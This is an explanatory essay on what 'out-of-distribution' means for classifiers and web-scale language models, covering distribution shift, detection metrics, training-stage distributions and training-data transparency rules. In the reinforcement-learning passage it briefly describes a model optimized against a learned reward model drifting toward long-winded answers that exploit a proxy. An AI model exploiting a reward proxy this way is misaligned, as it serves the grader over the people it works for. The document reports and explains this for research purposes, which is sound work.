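# Whether "out-of-distribution" stays meaningful for models pretrained on web-scale data

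## What "out-of-distribution" means in machine learning

In machine learning, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data that a model learned from. If a driving system's training images all show dry roads, a snowy street is OOD, and so is a kind of vehicle that appears in none of them. Engineers care about such inputs because a model is usually tested on data much like its training data, and good scores on those tests don't guarantee good performance on other data. The term developed around small models with one task and a known training set, which are still the easiest examples to learn from. Consider a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes, trained on several thousand photographs of cats and dogs. It outputs a probability for "cat" and one for "dog" for any picture, including OOD inputs such as a cartoon cat or a photograph of an airplane.

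### Distributions, and the assumption that nothing changes

A probability distribution describes how likely each possible outcome is, such as each face of a die. For the classifier, an outcome is a whole picture, and a small color picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers. Nearly all such lists look like television static. The distribution of pet photographs puts almost all of its probability on the tiny fraction that look like animals on sofas and lawns. Nobody can write this distribution down, because it is defined only by the process that produced the pictures, including which owners took them, which breeds they photographed, and which cameras they used. The training set is a finite sample from this distribution.

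Write X for the input and Y for its correct label. Their joint distribution splits into two parts:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

The first part, P(X), is how often each picture turns up. The second, P(Y | X), determines which label is right for a given picture.

Most of the theory of machine learning assumes that examples are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.: every example, during training and afterwards, is a separate draw from the same P(X,Y). The assumption buys a lot. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, set out the usual argument. Let L be a penalty for wrong answers. The average penalty of a classifier f on n examples is

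$$R_{emp}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

and as n grows this approaches the average penalty over the whole distribution. So a few thousand labelled photographs can tell an engineer how the classifier will do on millions of others, provided that the others come from the same source.

A cat-and-dog classifier also assumes that the classes in its training data are the only ones that exist. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls this the closed set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes. The classifier's two probabilities must add up to one for any picture, so it will divide all the probability between cat and dog even when the picture shows an airplane.

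### Covariate shift and semantic shift

The cartoon cat is an example of covariate shift (statisticians call an input variable a "covariate"). P(X) has changed because the training data contained no cartoons, but P(Y | X) has not, because a cartoon cat is still a cat. Tamang and colleagues give another example, in which the training photographs show a dog sitting on grass and the test photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Noise, blur, a new camera or a different hospital's scanner can also cause covariate shift.

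The airplane is a case of semantic shift, in which an input belongs to a class that training did not include. The classifier can only output "cat" or "dog", and both are wrong.

Researchers agree more on these two pictures than on the formulas. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a standard survey of the field, treat semantic shift as a change in P(Y), the mix of labels, which also changes P(X). Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y | X) and allow P(X) to stay the same. Valdenegro-Toro counts new classes as a change in the inputs and reserves "concept shift" for labels whose meaning varies with time or place, as the word for a soft drink does from region to region. The disagreement is only partly about terminology, because if the inputs keep their old distribution and only the right answers change, nobody can detect the shift by inspecting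 the inputs.

The two kinds of shift can also occur together, as when the pet classifier is given a cartoon airplane. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. Its example is a car's vision system, which might be shown a bicycle for the first time (a new category) or be used at night for the first time (old categories, new conditions).

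Shifts also vary in degree. A fox resembles a dog far more than an airplane does, so the literature calls the fox "near" OOD and the airplane "far" OOD. Near cases are usually harder to detect.

### Two goals under one name

The classifier should label the cartoon "cat", but it should give the airplane no label and perhaps alert a person. The first goal is OOD generalization, which means getting the answer right despite the shift. The second is OOD detection, which means recognizing that the input is foreign and not treating it as ordinary. Papers on both have "OOD" in their titles, so a reader who misses the difference may think they contradict each other.

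Yang and colleagues observe that researchers mostly study generalization under covariate shift, where the labels still apply, and detection under semantic shift, where the model should not predict anything. This division is more a convention than a rule. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) list several detectors designed to flag covariate shift, including one that separates rainy and snowy road images from sunny ones. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that no model can generalize to test data that bear no resemblance to the training data, and that even reasonable shifts are hard to handle all at once.

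The goals can also conflict. A detector that rejects everything unlike a pet photograph will reject the cartoon cat, even when the classifier would have labelled it correctly. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors, meant to catch new classes, relied so heavily on surface differences that they tended to reject familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. The same surface differences partly explained their good results on far OOD images.

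The opposite failure is to miss an out-of-distribution input, such as an airplane. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane "dog" instead of giving each label a probability near 50%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Training rewards the classifier only for telling cats from dogs, and the features it uses to do so may happen to be strongly dog-like for an airplane. Nothing in training encourages it to represent what cats and dogs have in common and airplanes lack.

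### How researchers score a detector: AUROC

A detector usually gives each input a score, with higher scores indicating more unfamiliar inputs, and whoever deploys it picks a threshold above which it flags an input as OOD. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs correctly flagged against the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

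Suppose three photographs of pets score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two of airplanes score 0.5 and 0.9. The airplane scores higher in five of the six pairs of one airplane and one pet, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Measured AUROCs vary widely with the choice of out-of-distribution data. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, used the spread of its predicted probabilities as the score, and got an AUROC of 0.97 for telling digits from pictures of clothing, although the network still gave some clothing pictures very confident digit labels. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tried to detect dogs, scoring each picture by how far the network's internal features for it lay from those of the training classes. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance, because training had never required the network to learn the features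 that distinguish a dog from a cat. An AUROC therefore measures how well a score separates two particular datasets, and a detector that does very well on one pair may be useless on another.

### The objection that "different" is too loose

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, object to the definition that most of this work assumes, that data are OOD whenever they come from a different distribution. They argue that the term is ambiguous and that people may therefore believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

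Under the bare definition, a dataset can be out-of-distribution even if none of its members would be unusual in the training set. A collection of nothing but tabby cats on sofas has a different distribution from the training set, yet every picture in it could be a training picture. Zhang and Wischik (2022) give a similar example with normal distributions in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. If the training data follow a normal distribution centered on zero and the new data follow a much narrower one with the same center, the two distributions differ, but the new points all lie where the training distribution is densest, and none of them is an outlier.

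There is also no natural boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues took a network that was right on 93.7% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and brightened the images step by step. Accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. It is unclear whether the images are already OOD at two, where the network still gets four in five right. A geometric definition that counts an input as in-distribution only if it lies in the region that blends of the training examples would fill would make almost all new images OOD, including ordinary test images. Guérin and colleagues cite a result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new examples almost never fall in that region when the data has as many dimensions as images do.

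In place of the single loose notion Farquhar and Gal distinguish four kinds of OOD data. Applied to the pet classifier, the names can be read like this:

- *Transformed distributions* result from some operation on the original data, such as blurring or darkening the same pet photographs.
- *Related distributions* share something important with the original without being altered copies of it. Cartoon cats and dogs would qualify, or pet photographs from a country with other breeds.
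- *Complement distributions* hold what the original leaves out. The airplane belongs here, along with the fox and everything else that is neither cat nor dog.
- *Synthetic distributions* are artificial, for instance images of random colored noise.

A method that copes with blurred photographs has not been shown to handle airplanes, and a detector that catches random noise may still miss a fox. Farquhar and Gal therefore offer a template for stating the scope of the shift being studied. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, had similarly criticized the common practice of labeling one dataset OOD relative to another simply because they are different datasets. They wanted the distinction to be based on meaning, in a context that the researcher specifies.

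Calling an input OOD is therefore useful only if we specify a *reference distribution*, against which we judge the input familiar or novel, and a measure of similarity. Both are easy to specify for the pet classifier, because its owner has the training photographs and can say whether color, shape or species matters.

### From pictures to text

Language models work on text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, a model outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token in a text gives a probability for the whole text. The model therefore defines a distribution over texts, whereas the pet classifier did not define one over pictures. A chatbot produces its answers one token at a time, choosing each according to the model's next-token probabilities.

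The older vocabulary also works for text when the task is narrow. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) uses a news classifier trained on the seven most popular categories. It treats stories from the remaining categories as near OOD, and reviews of films, hotels and restaurants as far OOD. Non-English texts form a separate group because they contain tokens the model had not seen. A general-purpose language model has no such list of categories and will continue a news story, a hotel review or a Polish poem, so it is much less clear which inputs should count as out-of-distribution.

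### Why detection mattered for safety

Li and colleagues trace the subject in deep learning to 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues called for methods robust to distribution shift, and Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple detection baseline that flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low. Researchers worried that a model would keep acting with full confidence where its training no longer applied. *Distributional Shifts*, a reference page on the AI safety forum LessWrong, describes how catastrophic behavior that is very rare on the original inputs can become probable as the inputs move away from them. Good average performance in testing would not reveal this risk.

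With detection, a model does not have to be right everywhere, because an agent that recognizes an unfamiliar input can defer to a human or another overseer. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that meets a scene unlike any in its training, warns the driver and hands back control. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, a forum post, describes a more ambitious use, in which a model of human values rates how good a situation is. A system that searches for highly rated situations may push the model's concepts beyond the range in which they are valid, and a detector could mark the edge of that range. There are separate theories of when an agent should defer, but all of these proposals need some signal to trigger the deferral.

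Using novelty as the signal assumes that the model is incompetent on unfamiliar inputs. Competence here means the probability that the model handles a given input correctly, by a stated standard. Valdenegro-Toro puts the assumption strongly, writing that outside the training set "failure is almost guaranteed". Zhang and Wischik write that one might expect outputs to be reliable on data like the training data and prone to error on substantially different data. Guérin and colleagues call OOD detection a proxy because the real goal is to catch the model's mistakes, which researchers expect to find on unfamiliar inputs.

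The proxy can fail in two ways. If the classifier labels the cartoon cat correctly but the detector flags it anyway, the flag wastes a person's time and makes the system less useful. If the classifier mislabels an ordinary photograph of a cat as a dog, even a perfect novelty detector won't flag it, because the photograph isn't novel, and the error goes through. This second failure is the dangerous one, and better novelty detection doesn't reduce it.

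For the airplane, half of the assumption holds by construction. Guérin and colleagues note that a classifier cannot be right about a class that is missing from its list of answers, so flagging such an input never discards a correct label. A model that answers in free text has no such list, so only evidence can show whether it fails on unfamiliar inputs or succeeds on familiar ones.

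## What the training distribution of a web-scale model is

The pet classifier's training distribution could be defined as whatever produced its folder of photographs. For a large language model, people use "the training distribution" to mean at least four things: the finite set of text the model trained on, the process that gathered and selected this text, the separate data of each training stage, and the distribution over texts that the finished model has learned. They often switch between these meanings in the middle of an argument, even though an input can lie outside one and well inside another.

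A user might ask for a short Python function that removes repeated items from a list, a very common coding request, but word it like an old telegram: "NEED FUNCTION STOP REMOVE DUPLICATES FROM LIST STOP KEEP ORDER STOP". Whether this request is out-of-distribution depends on what we compare it with.

### The corpus as a finite list

A corpus is a collection of documents, and the most literal reading of "training distribution" is the corpus itself. Let c(x) be the number of times a sequence of tokens x occurs in it, and N the number of sequences of that length. Then

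$$\hat{P}(x) = \frac{c(x)}{N}$$

and x is outside when c(x) = 0. Anyone with a copy of the corpus can check this.

By this rule, almost everything is OOD. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains at most 10^13 of them. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but twenty words that a person types about their own problem are usually missing too. The telegram is almost certainly OOD, and so is the same request in plain English once the user adds a variable name and a few lines of their own data. Any test photograph that the pet classifier's owner held back from training would also be OOD, even though the owner held it back to have an ordinary picture that the classifier had not seen.

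Whether the training corpus contained the exact test data does matter for judging test results. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* raises this problem for models pretrained on a huge corpus and then trained further on a small dataset. Researchers who test such a model on data that differ from the small dataset may think they are measuring generalization to something new, when the pretraining corpus already contained the same data. As a way around this, the survey cites ObjectNet, a set of photographs that researchers took themselves, with unusual viewpoints, rotations and backgrounds, so that no existing training set could contain them. Models pretrained on the standard ImageNet collection did far worse on it. But once ObjectNet is online, a later crawl can add its photographs to a successor model's corpus.

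### The process that produced the corpus

In the classical theory the training set is only a sample, and the training distribution is the source from which it came. For a web-scale model the source is the web together with everything the developer does to it. Crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, collect whatever they can reach. Filters throw out pages that look worthless or harmful, another program removes duplicates, and the developer decides how much of each kind of text to use. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the result as a weighted mixture:

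$$P_{pre} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j P_j$$

Each P_j is the distribution of one source, such as code repositories or news sites, and α_j is its share of the mix. In this formula, each P_j already includes the effect of filtering. To show that effect separately, let k(x) be the probability that a document x survives filtering and deduplication. The training distribution is then roughly proportional to k(x) times the mixture of the raw sources.

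On this account, an input is outside the training distribution if the process would never or almost never produce it. A company's internal emails are outside, and so is an article behind a paywall that the crawler respects. Held-out text from the same sources as the training data is inside, as it should be.

The first difficulty is that the web changes over time. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists a crawl that ran from about March 2013 to May 2026, a period in which programming libraries and slang came and went. The resulting distribution mixes text from all those years and doesn't match the web on any one day. The cutoff also changes with each release. The latest collection date for GPT-6 Astra is August 6, 2026, while OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives February 2026. A news report from April 2026 is therefore too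 late for GPT-5.5's training data but may be in GPT-6 Astra's.

The training distribution depends on the developer's choices as much as on the web. Suppose two developers start from the same crawl, and one makes code 2% of the mix while the other makes it 20%. A typical Python file is then ten times as probable under the second mix. Removing duplicates can make text less probable, since a license notice that sits at the top of millions of files may survive only a few times. So a text's frequency on the web can differ widely from its frequency in training, and someone who knows only the web cannot tell by how much.

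Even the developer, who knows the weights, cannot compute P_j(x) for a given text, because nobody has a formula for the chance that the web produces, for example, a telegram about Python lists. In practice, people guess. Some programmer has probably posted such a telegram on a forum as a joke, but a quality filter may have removed it because it was all capitals with no punctuation.

Zhao thinks that pretraining on a broad mixture makes many domains less unusual for the model, because the mixture probably contains similar language or code, but also makes it hard to state which domains are covered. A model can then look robust only because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goals or the form of the interaction change.

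### A separate distribution for each stage

Pretraining is also only the first stage. Developers next train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, which they call supervised fine-tuning, and then on people's preferences between answers or on tasks that a program can grade. The data for these stages look little like web pages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, a position paper, argue that a single training distribution P is therefore too coarse, and give a definition relative to stages. Write D^(k) for the data distribution of stage k. An input x is OOD with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under D^(k) "in some specified sense", for instance if

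$$p_{D^{(k)}}(x) < \tau_k$$

for a threshold τ_k that may differ from stage to stage. The input is OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD with respect to some stage that is "operationally relevant to the task".

Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be familiar from pretraining but foreign to the fine-tuning data. They write that if the model then fails, the cause is a failure to follow instructions, not a lack of knowledge. Separating the two distributions is more useful than treating them as one, because these two kinds of failure need different fixes. Rewording the instruction might fix the first kind, but it wouldn't help with a programming language the model had never seen.

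The definition is weak because it doesn't specify which training stage is "relevant". A fine-tuning set is tiny compared with the web, so many reasonable requests will be unlike anything in it, and a request to a model trained in several stages can count as OOD relative to any of them. The definition therefore flags far too many requests unless someone decides beforehand which stage matters for which task. If they decide after seeing the model fail, the definition can explain the failure but can't be used to predict it.

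Training stages also add text that doesn't come from web crawls. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra partly on data from its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and that specialized models wrote further examples for domains, languages, tasks and formats where training data are scarce. OpenAI and its vendors also created data to represent real office work, some of it with experienced professionals. Developers can thus create text to fill gaps in web data, so telegram-style requests, for example, may be rare online but common in a developer's synthetic data.

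Users also add to the data. OpenAI may train on what people type into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, depending on their privacy settings. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists sources that include chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and possibly Anthropic employees' work with internal models. If the user has agreed, the telegram can become training data for a later model.

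Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to describe with a single training distribution. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The prompts may come from a fixed list, but the distribution of answers changes with each update because the updated model produces the next attempts. When an agent works through a long task, its input also includes its own earlier actions, so the distribution of inputs changes too.

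Zhao describes a version of this problem in training on human preferences. People compare answers from one version of a model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The developer then optimizes the first model against those predictions. As optimization continues, the first model produces more answers unlike the ones people judged, which Zhao calls the counterpart of covariate shift. If annotators tended to prefer detailed answers because the short ones left out qualifications, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the optimized model may become long-winded and less useful. In this case, the reward model receives the unfamiliar inputs, and it does so while the first model is still being trained.

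### The distribution that the model has learned

One candidate is the distribution q, the trained model's own estimate of what text is like. The model gives each text x a probability q(x), and an input is out-of-distribution when q(x) is low. This is the only candidate that gives a number for any text without access to the training data. Researchers only have to run the model to get these probabilities, which is why they use perplexity as a stand-in for a corpus they have never seen.

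Strictly speaking, nothing is outside q. As Zhao notes, a neural language model usually gives every token a nonzero probability, although the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. Calling a text out-of-distribution therefore requires a threshold, and raw probability is a bad measure for it because it shrinks as texts get longer. If each token has a probability of one in ten, a text of 10 tokens has a probability of 10^-10 and a text of 100 tokens has a probability of 10^-100, though neither is more unusual than the other. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over tokens.

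A worse problem is that q comes from the model whose reliability is in doubt. If the model learned some kind of text poorly, the probability it assigns to that text reflects the same failure. A low probability may mean that the text was rare in training, or that the model failed to learn a pattern that was present in the training data.

Post-training then changes what the probabilities are about. Developers commonly reward good answers while penalizing the model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself. Let π_ref(y | x) be the reference version's probability of answer y to prompt x, r(x, y) the reward, and β the price of drifting. Zhao proves a standard result about the best possible model π* for this objective. It implies that for any two answers a and b to the same prompt

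$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(b \mid x)}\; e^{\,[r(x,a) - r(x,b)]/\beta}$$

so the odds between two answers shift according to the difference in their rewards. Real training approximates this solution without reaching it exactly.

Suppose the reference version answers the telegram with a chatty explanation 90% of the time and with a bare function 10% of the time, and that the explanation earns a reward of 0 and the function a reward of 1. With β = 0.5, the odds of the function against the explanation grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability rises to 45%. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability is above 99.9%. The probability rises even though bare functions are no more common on the web than before. It now reflects both the grader's rewards and the pretraining data, and nobody can separate the two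 from the released model alone. Anyone using q as the reference distribution therefore has to specify which version of the model they mean, and outsiders often have access only to the last one.

### One telegram, several verdicts

The table shows whether the telegram would likely count as out-of-distribution under each reference distribution. Every row except the first is a judgment, not a measurement, and outsiders could not check the first row for a closed model.

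| Reference distribution | Is the telegram outside? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus, by exact text | Almost certainly yes | A search for the string |
| The process behind the pretraining corpus | Probably not, since telegrams and list functions are both common online | Knowledge of the filters and the mix |
| Instruction examples | Probably yes, unless the developer added odd formats on purpose | A look at the fine-tuning data |
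| Reinforcement learning | The task is probably inside, the wording perhaps not | A log of the prompts and attempts |
| The learned distribution | Depends on the threshold and the version of the model | A calculation on the model |

These rows give different results for the telegram example because they answer different questions. The corpus is the relevant row for checking whether a benchmark has leaked into training, while the fine-tuning examples are relevant if the model may be reading the request as text to continue rather than as an instruction to carry out. A safety proposal such as "defer when the input is OOD" has no definite meaning until its author specifies a row. In the telegram example, a current frontier model would almost certainly write the function rather than defer.

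### What outsiders can find out

How well anyone can check whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on how much of the training data they can see. Wang and colleagues call a reference distribution *fully observable* if a representative sample is available, *partially observable* if there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and *unobservable* if there is no sample at all. They place most pretraining data in the last two categories, especially for proprietary language and video models, and point out that detectors that require training samples or known sources then lack the data they need. They propose a system that looks for any usable sign that the model is handling an input badly, and then searches for information, calls a tool or asks a person. This may well be the right engineering approach, but such a sign need not have anything to do with a training distribution.

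The most detailed official information now comes from Europe. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage from pretraining to alignment and fine-tuning. But providers need not reveal the exact mix of sources, and they report the size of each type of data only by ticking one of three very broad ranges. To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not require providers to describe exactly how they curate their data. In terms of Zhao's mixture, the public learns the names of a few of the P_j and none of the weights α_j.

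For Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic's summary of July 2026 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top range, and more than one billion images. The text covers many languages, including small ones such as Basque and Breton, and the data also include code, mathematics, synthetic text, scanned or otherwise acquired physical texts, and the prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's own crawler collected pages from March 2024 to July 2026, and some of the data date from the month of the model's release. Among public datasets, Anthropic names Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and mentions specialized datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face without listing them. Anthropic (2026) also publishes a paragraph on the data for each of its newer models on its Transparency Hub. There it calls the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 a "proprietary mix" and names deduplication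 and classification among its filtering methods, but does not say what the classifiers keep.

OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra give the same size ranges and describe the text in the same words. They list different dates and different earlier models used to generate synthetic data, but a reader could not tell from them whether the share of code had doubled between the releases or stayed the same.

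Researchers who grade these documents are unimpressed. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) built a scheme of 242 metrics and applied it to the five summaries they could find by January 12, 2026, none of which came from a major provider. The large companies have since published theirs. The AI Accountability Lab's website *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grew out of this work, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models for which the lab believes a summary is due but missing. The lab gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Its separate assessment, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives that model's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and notes that Anthropic describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl.

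These grades measure how well a summary serves copyright holders and other people with legal rights, so they don't directly measure how useful it is to a researcher studying distribution shift. Some of the lab's complaints also matter to such a researcher. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers name Common Crawl without naming the version. Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web at intervals, and an outsider who knew the version could at least examine the raw pages the developer started from. The lab also found that no provider listed the specific websites it had crawled, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a list of the top 10% of domains. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the template for accepting approximate ranges where precise figures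 for size, composition and origin were possible.

American law requires no more detail. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes California's AB 2013, which makes developers post high-level summaries of their datasets, and compares such rules to nutrition labels. These summaries are not much use for judging whether a particular input resembles a model's training data.

Voluntary disclosure has mostly declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their flagship models, and the average fell to 40 from 58 the year before. Part of the drop may reflect new indicators and newly included companies, but most companies scored in both years also lost points, including Meta (29) and Mistral (37). Training data was among the most opaque topics. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to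 14 for xAI and Midjourney, so secrecy is at least partly a choice. Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about its data either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released weights for their flagship models, but their scores averaged 30.

The index found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests on which it reports scores. This matters for OOD research because, without that disclosure, an outsider who sees a closed model do well on a supposedly new benchmark cannot tell generalization from recall.

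### Corpora that anyone can search

A few developers publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases the training data of its OLMo language models along with the weights, so exact membership can be checked for these models. Reading through trillions of tokens for each query would take far too long. Infini-gram, a search engine for such corpora, avoids this by using an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there, much as a dictionary sorts words. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore adjacent in the list. The program finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the search range, and their positions give the count c(x). For a corpus of 10^13 tokens, about 43 halvings are enough.

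OLMoTrace takes an answer from an OLMo model, marks long passages that occur word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches post-training data as well as pretraining data, so a user can see whether a passage appears in a web page or in an instruction example.

With tools like these, a researcher could search for the telegram separately in the pretraining corpus and the fine-tuning data, which is close to what the definition by Wang and colleagues asks for. But exact search only finds matching strings. If it finds none, the corpus may still contain a telegram about something else or the same request in lower case, and the search can't determine whether either is similar enough to make the input familiar. Findings about OLMo also may not apply to Claude or GPT-6, whose developers chose different data sources and weighted them differently.

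Another way to get a checkable answer is to use a corpus small enough that one knows what is missing from it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this because its authors found true OOD data hard to define for massively pretrained models. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typos. The model read the text one character at a time, so that a misspelling could not change how a word was split into tokens. They then put one length-preserving typo into each of a chosen percentage of the words. For a model trained only on these stories, a typo is about as clear a case of OOD data as there can be, and the percentage sets the size of the shift. A model trained on the web would already be familiar with such misspellings.

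## Whether almost every input resembles the training data

A participant in an AI safety forum asked what "out-of-distribution" could mean for a language model. Such a model has seen practically every token in its vocabulary during training, and an unseen string of tokens can't be enough, because models routinely handle unseen strings. As an example, the participant invented a "fnurzle", an object that is pink, round, noisy, corrugated and made of glass, and asked a model what would happen if a person let go of one in a living room. Probably nobody had written that question before, but the model reasonably answered that the fnurzle would likely shatter.

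It is tempting to generalize from this. The web must contain thousands of accounts of people dropping glass objects, so perhaps the question was only superficially new, and perhaps the same is true of any question. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. The training corpus is vast.
2. Therefore nearly every input has a close relative in it.
3. Therefore nearly nothing is out-of-distribution.

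Step 1 is true. Step 2 is undefined without a measure of closeness, and different measures give very different results. Step 3 depends on the empirical claim that having something similar among billions of training documents is enough to make an input familiar to the model.

### Words and strings

Almost every word in standard language-model benchmarks also appears in public pretraining data. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), Kim, Chung and colleagues compared the words of ten benchmarks with 5% samples of two pretraining corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu (about 30.5 billion and 13.7 billion tokens). The samples covered 99.97% and 99.96% of the benchmark text when every occurrence of a word was counted, and 95.8% and 94.1% when each distinct word form was counted once. The second figures are lower because the missing forms are rare. The full corpora are twenty times larger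 and would cover more. Kim and colleagues found that corpora differ mainly in how often they contain the benchmark words, and that this frequency correlates with model accuracy.

But word coverage is a very weak measure of familiarity because it ignores word order. By this measure, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are equally familiar, and a contract with its words shuffled is as familiar as the original.

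Matching exact strings gives the opposite result, as the earlier count of 20-token sequences showed. The top size range in the European summaries begins at 10 trillion tokens, and even a corpus ten times that size (10^14 tokens) would contain almost none of the possible 20-token sequences.

Someone could reply that the missing strings are nearly all gibberish that no user would type. That is true, but it helps less than one might think. Suppose a writer has on average b sensible choices for each next word. There are then about b^n sensible strings of n words, and they outnumber the strings in the corpus when

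$$b > 10^{14/n}$$

For ten words, b has to be a little over 25, and for twenty words about 5. For a paragraph of fifty words, two choices per word are enough. So nearly every paragraph a person writes is a new string, however sensible it is.

Real data fit this estimate. Kim and colleagues also searched samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora for 13-word strings from 12 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items shared a 13-word string with any sample. The highest figure was 11.25%, for BoolQ, a benchmark whose questions come with a passage of text. These figures are lower bounds, because a search of the whole corpora would find more matches.

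Many of the same benchmark questions are almost completely familiar by one measure and almost completely new by the other. People who make the resemblance argument presumably mean something in between, such as similarity of meaning. Researchers usually measure that by having a neural network turn each text or picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treating two items as similar if their embeddings are close. But what counts as similar then depends on the network, and needn't match what a person would consider similar.

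*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a network trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 was shown the digits from 5 to 9. The experiment compared images by their "tangent features", which record how the network's output would change if each of its weights changed slightly. In these features, the trained digits formed neat clusters and the new ones did not. Even the 7 formed no cluster of its own, although it looks a lot like the 1 in the training data. Accuracy was higher where images were more similar to the training data in these features.

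### Inside and outside the convex hull

The forum participant also considered the shape that all the training inputs trace out in a model's internal space, and found the idea forced. Mathematics has a standard version of it. The convex hull of a set of training points x₁, …, x_N is the set of all their weighted averages:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i = 1$$

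The convex hull of a dataset is the smallest convex region that contains all its points. For pins stuck in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. By a common definition, a model interpolates when a new point lies inside the hull of its training data and extrapolates when the point lies outside, and many people expect models to do worse when they extrapolate.

Guérin and colleagues were referring to this region when they noted that almost no new image falls inside it. The result comes from Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. A point lies outside the hull if there is at least one direction in which it is more extreme than every training point. A space of a thousand dimensions has so many more separate directions than a flat board that nearly every new point is slightly more extreme than the training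 data in at least one of them.

They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi that shows how much data it would take to avoid this. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, as d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones goes to 0 if

$$N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to 1 if N is larger. With d = 100 the threshold is about 10^13 points, and with d = 200 it is about 6 × 10^27. These are only rough guides, because the theorem describes a limit, but they suggest that no web crawl will ever be big enough.

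Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial data on a single curve, where one number fixes the position of each point, and found that the amount of data needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions through which the curve bent. This counters the objection that real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, and perhaps lie on a thin surface that the training data cover well.

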